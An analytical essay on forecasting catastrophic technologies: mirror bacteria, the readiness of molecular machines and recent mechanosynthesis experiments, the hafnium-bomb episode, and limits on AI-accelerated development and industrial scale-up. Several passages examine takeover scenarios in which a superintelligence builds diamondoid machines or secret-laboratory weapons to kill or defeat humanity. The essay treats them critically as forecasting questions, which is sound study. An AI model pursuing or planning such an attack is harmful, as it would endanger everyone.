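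Most responses have aimed to prevent the creation of the first mirror cell. In 2025 the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore planned meetings on mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported that those who issued the warning did not believe anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at JCVI, said that year that "pretty much everyone agrees" it would be a very bad idea, although Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. According to kz24.news, in 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned of potentially catastrophic consequences, RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September. kz24.news also reports that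 the World Health Organization still considers the technology at least about a decade away. These proposals generally allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting medicines.

The estimate of 10 to 30 years therefore applies only if somebody tries. If people heed the warning, nobody will build a mirror bacterium by 2055, and anyone who scored the forecast only by that outcome would mark it wrong. A forecaster should give separate probabilities that someone will attempt it, that the attempt will succeed, and that the organism would spread if it escaped. Ordinary bacteria are good evidence that a mirror cell could work, but there is no natural record from which to estimate how far it would spread.

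## From physically possible to buildable: molecular machines

A mirror bacterium is almost certainly physically possible, but nobody can make one yet. To judge how far off such a device is, a forecaster can list the steps from present tools to a working version, find the first one nobody has carried out, and ask what blocks it. If the step needs a better instrument, money may be enough. If experts can't agree whether the step would work, somebody has to try it. Until then, dates for the later steps are mostly guesses, because people usually learn what is hard about a step by attempting it.

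NASA's technology readiness levels, a standard scale in engineering, run from 1, where someone has observed the basic principle, to 9, where the complete system has worked in real use. At level 3 an experiment has shown that the critical function works, and at level 4 the parts work together in a laboratory. A device is only as ready as its least ready essential part, so a spacecraft whose engine is at level 2 is also at level 2, even if its tanks are excellent. The scale describes what people have demonstrated and doesn't predict when a technology will advance, which means a technology can stay at level 3 for decades.

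Molecular machines, which would build products atom by atom, are a good case for this method because they have a detailed theory, a famous dispute, a development plan with dates, and, since late 2025, some experiments.

### What a design on paper can establish

The American engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). He called his method exploratory engineering, which means analysing designs that known physics permits but present tools cannot build. Nobody can test such a design, so Drexler left wide safety margins and avoided anything that depended on disputed physics. If one conservative design would work, it sets a lower bound on what people with mature tools could do, so he didn't need to find the best design.

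One of his central calculations deals with heat. Atoms never stop jiggling, and a tool that jiggles too far will put its atom in the wrong place. For a tool held in position with stiffness k_s, the typical displacement is

σ = √(k_B T / k_s)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, σ is about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. Such a tool would almost never drift as far as the wrong atom. With a stiffness of 0.1, σ is 0.2 nanometres, which is more than that distance. This is why Drexler wanted to build with diamond and similarly stiff materials.

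The formula shows that thermal motion does not rule out placing atoms at room temperature. But it assumes a stiff tool, and does not address how to make the first diamond tool without already having one. Safety margins also protect only against errors in the quantities that designers include. The designers of Castle Bravo left out the lithium-7 reaction, and no reasonable margin on the other reactions would have made up for the omission. Drexler sketched a desktop factory that could make about a kilogram of product per hour. It would have an enormous number of moving parts, so there are many places where its designers could overlook a similar effect.

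We also can't tell from a sound design when it will be built. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the theory of reaching space by rocket in 1903. He was right about what was possible, but nobody could have worked out from his equations that the first satellite would launch 54 years later, in 1957.

### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. In a September 2001 Scientific American article, Smalley first argued that a single machine would be too slow. If it placed a billion atoms per second, it would need about 19 million years to assemble 12 grams of carbon. He accepted that self-replicating machines would solve this problem, but then questioned whether even one could work.

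Smalley gave two reasons why it could not. A chemical reaction involves many atoms in a space about a nanometre across, and a machine that controlled all of them would need a finger for each. The fingers are made of atoms too, so they wouldn't fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and might not come off in the right place.

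Drexler replied in open letters, and Chemical & Engineering News published an exchange between the two men in December 2003. He said he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive group by an ordinary chemical bond and press it against a chosen site, and the shape of the tool would determine which reaction occurred. He cited enzymes and the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, as evidence that molecular machinery can direct reactions.

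Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could make only the kinds of things life makes, not steel or silicon chips. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they didn't rely on enzymes, because pushing two molecules together does not make them react in the desired way. Drexler said his machines would work without a solvent and would position molecules mechanically instead of relying on random collisions. The exchange ended with Smalley accusing Drexler of frightening children with stories of self-replicating robots.

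Smalley's objection about fingers identified a limit of one design, which Drexler did not use. Smalley's question about chemistry was much better. A tool can bring a carbon atom to the right spot and still take the atom away again when it withdraws, or pull up part of the surface. Whether that happens depends on which bond breaks first, and in 2003 neither man had an experiment to settle it.

In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined the question for Congress in *A Matter of Size*. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group set up to build Drexler's kind of factory, quotes the main finding. The committee said that people had calculated theoretical efficiencies for such systems, but that it could not reliably predict which reactions the systems could carry out, how fast they would run or how often they would make mistakes. It knew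 of no verifiable experimental results that would support a prediction, and it recommended experiments to provide "ground truth for abstract models".

That was more useful than a verdict for either side because it identified the missing quantities, which a catastrophe forecast also needs. For example, a factory that makes one mistake in a thousand steps and one that makes one in a trillion can both be consistent with *Nanosystems*, but only the second could copy itself without extensive repair.

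### The first attempt to build one

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the collaboration informally in 2000. They divided the work into four capabilities: building diamond by mechanical placement of atoms, assembling the resulting parts under computer control, running millions of assembly lines in parallel, and designing the machines. The first is a form of mechanosynthesis, the use of mechanical force and precise positioning to make chosen chemical bonds. The published plan called for the first three stages to be finished by 2023 and commercial nanofactories to be on sale by 2030.

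By 2010 the Nanofactory Collaboration had 25 participants at 13 institutions. It estimates that donated time and equipment were worth about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, below the $1 million to $5 million a year it considered ideal. Most of its output was theoretical. In 2007 it completed an analysis of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools that could, in theory, build both diamond and the tools themselves.

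One of the simulations shows how much depended on untested details. The tool was a small cage of carbon with germanium atoms at the tip, which held a pair of carbon atoms. It had to press the pair against a diamond surface and then let go. Once the pair had bonded to the diamond, pulling the tool away had to break the pair's bonds to the tool and leave its bonds to the surface intact. The wrong bonds could easily break, since the calculated energy was lower if the tool took the carbon back. In the first simulations the germanium tool failed to leave its carbon behind four times out of five, and a similar tool with silicon failed every time. A later paper used a more detailed simulation and reported that the germanium tool succeeded reliably.

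Nobody could test which paper was right. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had been one of the sceptics. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him complaining at a 2005 debate that no one had performed even the most basic step, removing a hydrogen atom from a diamond surface. But he approved of the attempt to do experiments and joined the collaboration. A British research council supported his work from 2008 to 2013.

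He gave up on diamond after ten months. An experimenter has to see the surface atom by atom to know whether a tool has placed an atom, and apparently only one group had ever managed that with the diamond surface in question. The team moved to silicon, which is much easier to image, and used a microscope tip to flip pairs of surface atoms back and forth. The theorists had spent years choosing the best tool for diamond, but their plan had hardly considered imaging, the step that stopped the experiment.

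In 2023 titotal, the pseudonymous physicist who has examined whether molecular machines are feasible, reviewed this history. He found little published work after about 2013 and judged the field more or less dead. He said the researchers had not even managed to deposit a few carbon atoms on diamond. He guessed that at the current rate molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years, if it ever arrived.

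This was a fair reading of the scientific journals, but some of the work had moved into a company. Nanofactory Corporation had existed since at least 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company, which makes banknotes and passports, bought it in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, by a scientist at the firm. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), by the same scientist, explains that patent applications had replaced journal articles. A forecaster who measures progress by counting papers will underestimate any field whose leading group has a commercial reason not to publish them. Patents, job advertisements and corporate purchases are worth checking before anyone concludes that work in a field has stopped.

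### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

The company, now CBN Nano Technologies of Ottawa, has since published a series of preprints. Its method changes how a scanning tunnelling microscope works. The microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the tiny electric current between them. The exact arrangement of atoms in the tip is usually unknown, which is a serious problem if the tip must also serve as a chemical tool.

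Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, put the sharp points on the surface instead. They scattered tall molecules over one piece of silicon and moved the flat end of a second piece above them. Each upright molecule acts as a tip that images the flat end, where fabrication takes place. Because all the molecules have the same known structure, the experimenter knows what the tool is made of and can move to a fresh one after each use.

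Each molecule carried an iodine atom as a protective cap. The team removed the cap with a voltage, lined the molecule up with a chosen hydrogen atom on the flat silicon, and set the voltage to zero. They then moved the two closer together until the hydrogen transferred to the molecule. In 27 of 28 trials, the molecule removed a single hydrogen atom.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went from removing atoms to adding them. They stripped two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to make a reactive site. Then they pressed the site with an uncapped molecule that held a pair of carbon atoms on a germanium atom, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time until something changed. When they pulled the molecule away, the bond to germanium broke and the carbon stayed on the silicon. The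 transfer worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent.

The result illustrates why the 2006 committee asked for experiments. The calculated bond strengths were 5.200 electronvolts for germanium to carbon and 5.139 for silicon to carbon. Based on bond strength alone, the tool should, if anything, have taken its carbon back, but it nearly always left it on the surface. Smalley's worry about sticky fingers was reasonable, but the problem proved manageable with this tool and this surface.

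The team used the method to place nine carbon pairs in an X. They also stacked two pairs to make a chain of four carbon atoms, the longest so far. For two such chains side by side, the four placements succeeded at rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent, which multiply to about a 70 percent chance of completing the eight-atom pattern without an error.

The results depended on the surface as much as on the tool. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, without preparing a site, and the molecule left its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled out a silicon atom. The team could plan only about five steps in a row. They then shortened the molecule's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon to make a stronger bond. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin, four degrees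 above absolute zero, and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms, and in one case to pick up a stray atom left behind by an earlier step.

*Mechanosynthesis*, a review in the cryonics publication Biostasis, concludes that these experiments substantially support Drexler against Smalley. Cryonicists, who freeze dead people in the hope of reviving them, have hoped for molecular repair machines for decades, so they have a stake in the answer, but the conclusion seems right within limits. Smalley doubted that mechanical positioning without water or enzymes could produce a chosen reaction, and in a few cases it now has. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote all three papers. The experiments also make the 2023 study's verdict on carbon placement out of date, though the carbon was placed on silicon, not diamond.

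### From four carbon atoms to a factory

Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) calls the work another step towards advanced nanotechnology but not yet the leap to a molecular assembler. The list of steps shows how many remain, using the same labels as those used earlier for the claims in a scenario.

| Step | Best result so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
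| Remove a chosen atom by mechanical force | Hydrogen and silicon, from silicon surfaces | Demonstrated |
| Place carbon at a chosen site | 93 percent success on prepared silicon at 4 kelvin | Demonstrated |
| Build a stiff three-dimensional part | A chain of four carbon atoms | Extrapolated |
| Reload a used tool and carry on automatically | Experimenters move to a fresh molecule | Imagined |
| Assemble such parts into a working machine | None | Imagined |
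| Run millions of machines in parallel | None | Imagined |
| Have the system copy itself | None | Imagined |

The third step is the first that nobody has done, and errors are one obvious obstacle. With 93 percent success at each operation, the chance of completing 100 operations without a mistake is about 0.07 percent. To have an even chance of completing a million, a machine would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million. The silicon-removing tool's 100 successes in 100 attempts don't come close to establishing that, since its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. A machine can also find and repair its mistakes, as the Ottawa team did once by hand, but inspecting its work takes time.

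Time is the second obstacle. The Nanofactory Collaboration expected a medical robot a few thousandths of a millimetre across to contain many billions of atoms. If one microscope placed a pair of carbon atoms every hour, a rate chosen for illustration, it would need about 57,000 years to place a billion atoms. This is Smalley's first objection again. The answer is still to use many machines in parallel that can make more machines, but no such machines exist.

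By Drexler's formula, a tool at 4 kelvin jiggles about one-ninth as much as it would at room temperature, so a floppy molecule in the experiment holds as steady as one 75 times as stiff would at room temperature. Cowie and colleagues list the sideways flexibility of their tool as one possible reason why it sometimes took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site. Warming the tool would make that problem worse. At 77 kelvin the jiggling is still only half what it would be at room temperature, so the result there is encouraging but doesn't show that the tool would work at room temperature.

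Mechanical placement of carbon is probably at level 3 on the readiness scale. A nanofactory is at level 2, since most of its essential parts are still only concepts. The new results should shorten a forecast that assumed the field had stopped making progress, but I would be wary of extrapolating a trend from three papers by one company.

Investment is also an unreliable guide to what can be built. In October 2026 a Californian company, Atomic Machines, announced that it had raised $250 million for a system it calls the Matter Compiler. People who follow the field had named the company as a possible builder of molecular machines. But The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay* reports that the company's devices have features as small as a few microns, and that its first product is a power switch for data centres. A micron is about 6,500 times the distance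 between neighbouring atoms in diamond. The company may have a good business, but it is not placing atoms, and its funding isn't evidence that anyone can do so.

### The argument that biology is a floor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, has made molecular machines the best-known example of how a superintelligence might kill everyone. In a 2022 essay he described "diamondoid bacteria", his own term for microscopic machines that would live on sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill people all at once. He called the scenario a lower bound, meaning that a smarter planner would find something at least as effective.

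The example draws on a general argument that starts from the cell, which shows that tiny self-copying factories can exist. But natural selection built cells from proteins, which fold and hold their shape largely through weak attractions that Yudkowsky compares to static cling. A bond between two carbon atoms is more than ten times as strong as a typical hydrogen bond, one of the attractions that hold a folded protein together, and diamond is about 50 times as stiff as bone. On this argument, an engineer who used strong bonds throughout could make machines that cut through cells as easily as steel cuts flesh. Yudkowsky argues that evolution never did so because it moves only in small steps.

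Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same reasoning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. They argue that biology shows the least that molecular technology can do, and that there is no good reason to think it is also close to the most. They present molecular machines as one example of what a superintelligence might build, and their case that it would defeat humanity does not depend on them.

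The first half of the argument is hard to dispute, since it would be surprising if evolution had found the best possible use of every element. The second half is weaker because strength is only one property among many. The physicist who wrote the 2023 study objected that the backbone of a protein is a chain of strong bonds, and that the weak attractions let it bend. An enzyme binds a molecule, changes shape and releases it, which a rigid block of diamond cannot do. A protein can often refold after being heated. Yudkowsky replied that the detail did not matter for his purpose, since a cell breaks at its weakest links. That is a good answer about what a diamond machine could do to a cell, but it doesn't show how to build one.

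Another critic argued in 2023 that self-replicating machines superior to all life are unlikely for a long list of chemical reasons. A few of them carry most of the weight:

- Without a liquid, parts this small would stick to one another. Water is the best liquid available, and a machine full of water faces much the same limits as a cell.
- Building diamond takes highly reactive ingredients, which have to be kept in a vacuum. A tiny machine would leak as it moved materials in and out, and pumping the gas away again would take too much energy.
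- Controlled chemistry needs molecules that flex, and at room temperature flexible molecules shake too much for a rigid arm to aim them.

The critic concluded that a machine with all these problems fixed would contain a complete working cell, which would make its rigid arms useless.

Readers replied that the list changes one feature of a cell at a time and shows that each change fails, whereas an engineer could change several at once. A machine powered by electricity, for example, wouldn't have to pass fuel molecules through the wall of its vacuum chamber. Others said that requiring machines to be superior to life is too strict a test, because a dry factory could copy itself more slowly than bacteria and still make computers or weapons that bacteria can't.

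The tools in the Ottawa experiments are rigid cages, unlike enzymes, and they carry out selective reactions without water. The claim that controlled chemistry requires flexible molecules was therefore too strong, at least at low temperatures. The experiments don't resolve the vacuum objection, because all the reactions took place in an ultra-high vacuum inside a laboratory instrument.

A factory in a vacuum chamber, with mains power, purified ingredients and a cooling system, avoids most of the chemical objections. Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in 2004 that useful molecular manufacturing would not need any machine that could copy itself in the wild. But such a factory can't consume the biosphere, and an AI using one against people would still have to build, supply and defend it. A machine that copies itself outdoors has to carry its own vacuum, find its own ingredients and get rid of its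 own waste heat. Progress towards the factory is only weak evidence that the outdoor replicator can be built, but catastrophe scenarios often conflate the two.

Yudkowsky's route to the factory has a similar gap. He suggests that a superintelligence would first design machines made of protein, which existing biology can produce, and use them to build stiffer ones. Drexler proposed something similar. But a protein arm is soft, and by the formula above, a soft arm at room temperature wanders by more than the distance between atoms. A clever design might avoid this problem, for instance by letting the parts lock together so that nothing has to hold them still. The problem looks like a design limit rather than a law of nature, so a forecaster shouldn't set the probability to zero, but anyone who relies on this route should explain how the first stiff part gets made. Whether AI could find the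 answer quickly is a separate question about the speed of research.

### When the energy is real and the trigger is not

The history of the hafnium bomb shows what can happen when people skip the first undemonstrated step. Hafnium-178 has an excited form, or isomer, whose nuclei each store 2.4 million electronvolts and decay with a half-life of 31 years. This physics is well tested. One gram holds about 1.3 billion joules, as much as 300 kilograms of TNT, but left alone it gives off only about one watt. A weapon would have to release the energy all at once.

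In 1999 a team led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported a possible trigger. When they aimed X-rays from a dental machine at a sample, gamma rays from the isomer increased by about 4 percent. If X-rays of less than 0.1 million electronvolts could release 2.4 million, a small but enormously powerful bomb seemed conceivable. In 2001 physicists at Argonne National Laboratory tried again with a far more intense X-ray beam and found no effect. Other specialists had been sceptical from the start, because the team's result required the reaction to be much more likely than nuclear theory allowed. The Pentagon's research agency still put several million dollars into the idea, but no one has made the trigger work.

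The hafnium bomb forecast depended on a trigger to release the isomer's stored energy, and the case for that trigger rested on a small effect reported by one group. A calculation of the weapon's energy would still have looked excellent, because the stored energy was real and anyone could check the figure. Someone who assigned a probability of 1 to the stored energy and 0.01 to the trigger would have given the weapon at most a 1 percent chance, before asking how to produce the isomer in quantity.

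The evidence for mechanosynthesis is stronger. A success rate of 93 percent on nearly 200 attempts is too high to be background noise, and the images of the carbon match what simulations predict. But the evidence again comes from one group, which has patents and a product to develop, and Biostasis lists independent replication as an open question. If a second laboratory placed carbon pairs with a similar success rate, that would strengthen the case more than another hundred placements in Ottawa.

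## How far AI could shorten development time

Most estimates of how long a technology will take, including those for molecular machines, assume that people will do the research. Many current catastrophe scenarios assume instead that advanced AI will do it and compress decades of engineering into months. A forecaster can test this assumption by dividing the project into thinking, computing, experiment, fabrication and scaling up, then estimating how much AI would speed up each part. The project will still take at least as long as its slowest part, however much AI speeds up the others.

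The arithmetic comes from computing. In 1967 the engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If a part that takes a share p of the total time goes s times faster, and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project would take people 20 years, and 40 percent of that is thinking. If AI thinks 1,000 times faster, the eight years of thinking shrink to three days, but the other 12 years remain. If thinking is 95 percent of the project, the whole project takes one year and a week. The result depends far more on the share of the project that is thinking than on how much faster AI thinks. In the 40 percent case, an AI that thinks only 10 times faster than people finishes less than ten months later than one that thinks 1,000 times faster.

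Here p is a share of calendar time, which can be very different from a share of the work. If researchers write papers while a six-month test runs, an AI that writes the papers instantly saves no time, because the test still takes six months. p should include only the time when the rest of the project is waiting for somebody to think. A forecaster who estimates p from salaries or timesheets will usually overestimate it.

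AI would probably speed up the other parts too, by different amounts, so the forecaster can divide the time for each part by its speed-up and add the results. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Part | Time with people | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 8 years | 1,000 | 3 days |
| Computing | 1 year | 10 | 5 weeks |
| Experiment | 5 years | 3 | 20 months |
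| Fabrication | 3 years | 2 | 18 months |
| Scaling up | 3 years | 2 | 18 months |
| Whole project | 20 years | About 4 | 4 years 9 months |

For the project to finish within a year, its last three parts would have to go about 12 times faster. So the claim that AI will do this project in months is mostly about how fast laboratories and factories can work, even if all the evidence offered is about how well AI reasons.

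### Fewer experiments, or more at once

Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, but better planning can change the list. Suppose the five years of experiments are 60 month-long tests, done one after another. If AI finds a route that needs only 20 tests, and the laboratory can run four at once, the work takes five months. This is a twelvefold speed-up, even though each test still takes a month.

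The atomic bomb shows how much the choice of technical approach can matter. Frisch and Peierls's idea of using pure uranium-235 made an air-dropped bomb feasible, which faster work on the earlier approach would not have done. Doing their calculation 1,000 times faster would have saved almost no time, because separating the isotopes took years.

Tests can run at the same time if they don't depend on one another. Even when each result decides the next test, a laboratory can sometimes run every test it might need at once. If each test takes a month and has two possible results, a chain of five involves 31 possible tests, and a laboratory that ran them all together would finish in one month instead of five. This doesn't work if each test needs the physical product of the one before. For example, an experimenter stacking carbon atoms on a surface has to place the lower pair before the upper one.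 The minimum time for a project is therefore the time taken by the longest chain of steps that have to happen in order, and a forecaster should ask an advocate of rapid development to describe that chain.

### The case for a century of progress in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They think AI will probably match all human research effort within two decades, and their argument is mainly about what happens after that.

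Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available to run AI grows 2.5-fold each year, while the amount needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold. Together, these trends could increase the effective number of AI researchers 25-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year, which is still a 10-million-fold increase over a decade. They calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would take only about a 600-fold increase.

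Results grow more slowly than effort, because ideas get harder to find and because researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's work. A simple model of the kind economists use for this is

dA/dt = c × A^φ × R^λ

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. A value of φ below 1 means that ideas get harder to find, and a value of λ below 1 means that extra researchers partly waste their effort. If R would otherwise have kept growing at 4 percent a year, the increase needed for a century of progress in a decade depends only on λ. It is about 900-fold if λ is 1, which is close to Forethought's figure, about 26,000-fold if λ is 0.5, and about 30 million-fold if λ is 0.25. The conservative scenario is comfortably sufficient in the first two cases but falls short in the third. Nobody knows λ well, especially for millions of AI researchers who may all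 think alike.

The model also treats research as pure thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress, so they require ten times as much growth in research effort. That adjustment is enough only if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. By Amdahl's formula, no amount of thinking can produce a tenfold acceleration if more than a tenth of the calendar time is spent on things AI can't speed up or avoid.

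One of their replies is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply most of it even if particle physics and drug trials hardly advanced. This is a fair defence of a claim about the average, but it doesn't support a catastrophe scenario that depends on one particular technology. Progress in mathematics, for example, wouldn't by itself produce a machine that can place individual carbon atoms.

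Their better reply is that AI would learn far more from each experiment. If laboratory time were the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best tests and analysing the results. AI could also reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. How much this would help depends on the field. In the Ottawa experiments, for example, a planner relying on the calculated bond strengths would have rejected a tool that worked.

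AI research might also accelerate itself. Let r be the number of times that software performance doubles when total research input doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, each doubling of input takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last, and any number of doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first, so something else would have to end the process. With r at 0.8, each takes 15 percent longer than the last, so growth slows.

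Forethought cites estimates from several kinds of software that put r above 1, and gives roughly even odds that such a feedback loop would produce accelerating progress. Some of the gains these estimates attribute to researchers may have come from computer chips, because the numbers of both grew together. AI research also requires experiments, and researchers often wait days for one to finish. An AI that thinks faster but gets no extra chips has to wait too, unless it learns more from each experiment.

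### How fast robots and factories could multiply

Scaling up production needs its own time estimate, because a design does no harm until it is built. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect physical industry to accelerate in three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. Nanotechnology would come last.

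In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill later discussed the case for doubling every week. If the fastest rates depend on nanotechnology, forecasters can't use them to predict how soon it will arrive.

Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reached a similar figure by a different method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used 2017 US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, and John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can reproduce itself. He calculated that with robots in place of workers, output could double about every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. The present economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes and nobody would be available to run extra machines.

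That rate applies to an economy that is already automated. Growth would be slower during the transition, because autonomous robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

Binder also considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in 20. He argues that output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. Amdahl's formula gives the same limit when p is 95 percent, but months saved on theory can't be used to speed up a chemical reaction the way workers can be moved to another job. Binder's argument therefore works well for making more of something factories can already make, but is much weaker for developing something new.

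The economist Robin Hanson writes in Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that human economies doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar proportions would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But the pattern rests on only two transitions, too few to trust, and it does not explain what would cause a third.

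Binder's tables cover whole industries, while *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines the parts and factories needed to make robots. It estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Each humanoid needs about six planetary reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force at a heavy joint. The world makes about three million of these reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if none went to other uses. Most other parts are plentiful. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries.

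They also looked at wars, when governments and buyers suddenly wanted far more of some products. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiplier became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. American fighter production, for instance, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War. The United States took four years to build up synthetic rubber production from almost nothing, even with government money and wartime urgency.

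| Source | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming Bias, industry today | 15 years | 150 years |
| Binder, fully automated economy | 1 to 2 years | 10 to 20 years |
| Denain and Rivière, established robot types after a demand shock | 10 to 16 months | 8 to 13 years |
| Davidson and MacAskill, fastest case | 1 week | 10 weeks |

The last column assumes ten doublings at a constant rate, which no wartime industry has managed. Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand for humanoid robots surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If they reached 10 million and doubled output every year after that, they would still need more than eight years to make one robot for each of the world's 3.5 billion workers. Denain and Rivière assume human managers and mostly leave out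 robots that build robots, so their figures suit the first few years of an expansion better than the later ones.

A few years from the first capable robots looks too short for AI to stop needing human maintainers, but a decade or two looks possible. The doubling time hardly affects a scenario that needs only one workshop full of robots, because enough robots already exist for that.

### Why adoption may be slow, and when that matters

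Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades. They say better AI is only the start of a long process, which Narayanan divides in *AI as Normal Technology* into new methods, products that use them, early adoption, and the necessary changes to organisations and laws that follow. Prospect gives two of their examples: hospital systems that predict sepsis have often failed in real use, and self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

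In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises the argument about testing. An AI that has to work in the world must learn from real failures. Its developers have to wait for those failures to happen, and people may refuse to take part while it is still unreliable.

In a guide to their argument on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they would expect gradual effects even if AI capabilities kept advancing rapidly, because the obstacles lie outside the AI and it can't remove them by improving its own design. They mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

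Binder answers that diffusion delays an industrial explosion without preventing it, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like skilled immigrants than like a new kind of machine. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects can be gradual at first and later become unlike those of past technologies. Both points are reasonable, but a delay of a few years matters to a dated forecast, and the decades of difficulty in replacing an air traffic system suggest that the delay may be longer.

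Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI will spread slowly, wrote in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption to cause harm. For catastrophe forecasts, this is the most important limit on their argument. Their case that society can cope with misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. A forecaster should therefore add diffusion delays to a scenario that needs a whole economy to automate, but leave most of them out of one that needs a single secret laboratory.

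A secret laboratory would still have to do experiments, and it could not run a full-scale test of a weapon meant to kill everyone and then correct the faults. The weapon's builders would have to rely on small tests and calculation. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test relied on the same methods and underestimated its yield by a factor of about 2.5.

### What the evidence up to 2026 shows

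New benchmark scores won't settle much of the disagreement about how far AI could shorten development time. *Why They Disagree* found that people on opposite sides of the debate about existential risk mostly disagree about forecasts and causes, and rarely about present facts. Results from physical work are more useful, but there are few.

The best evidence is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to do a set of demanding biology tasks without human help. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

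With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and a small harm, but makes a tenfold benefit very unlikely. For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. AI seems to have helped people start and continue the tasks more than it helped them finish.

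People with AI planned faster, submitting their first requests for materials sooner, but they were about as likely as the others to ask for the right ones. This fits Amdahl's formula well. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement after seeing it.

The trial tested beginners, so it can't show how much AI speeds up an expert team, and the models it used are now more than a year old. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The 2025 trial is decent evidence that the models of that year didn't replace hands-on skill, but weak evidence about what an AI could do with robots and a laboratory of its own.

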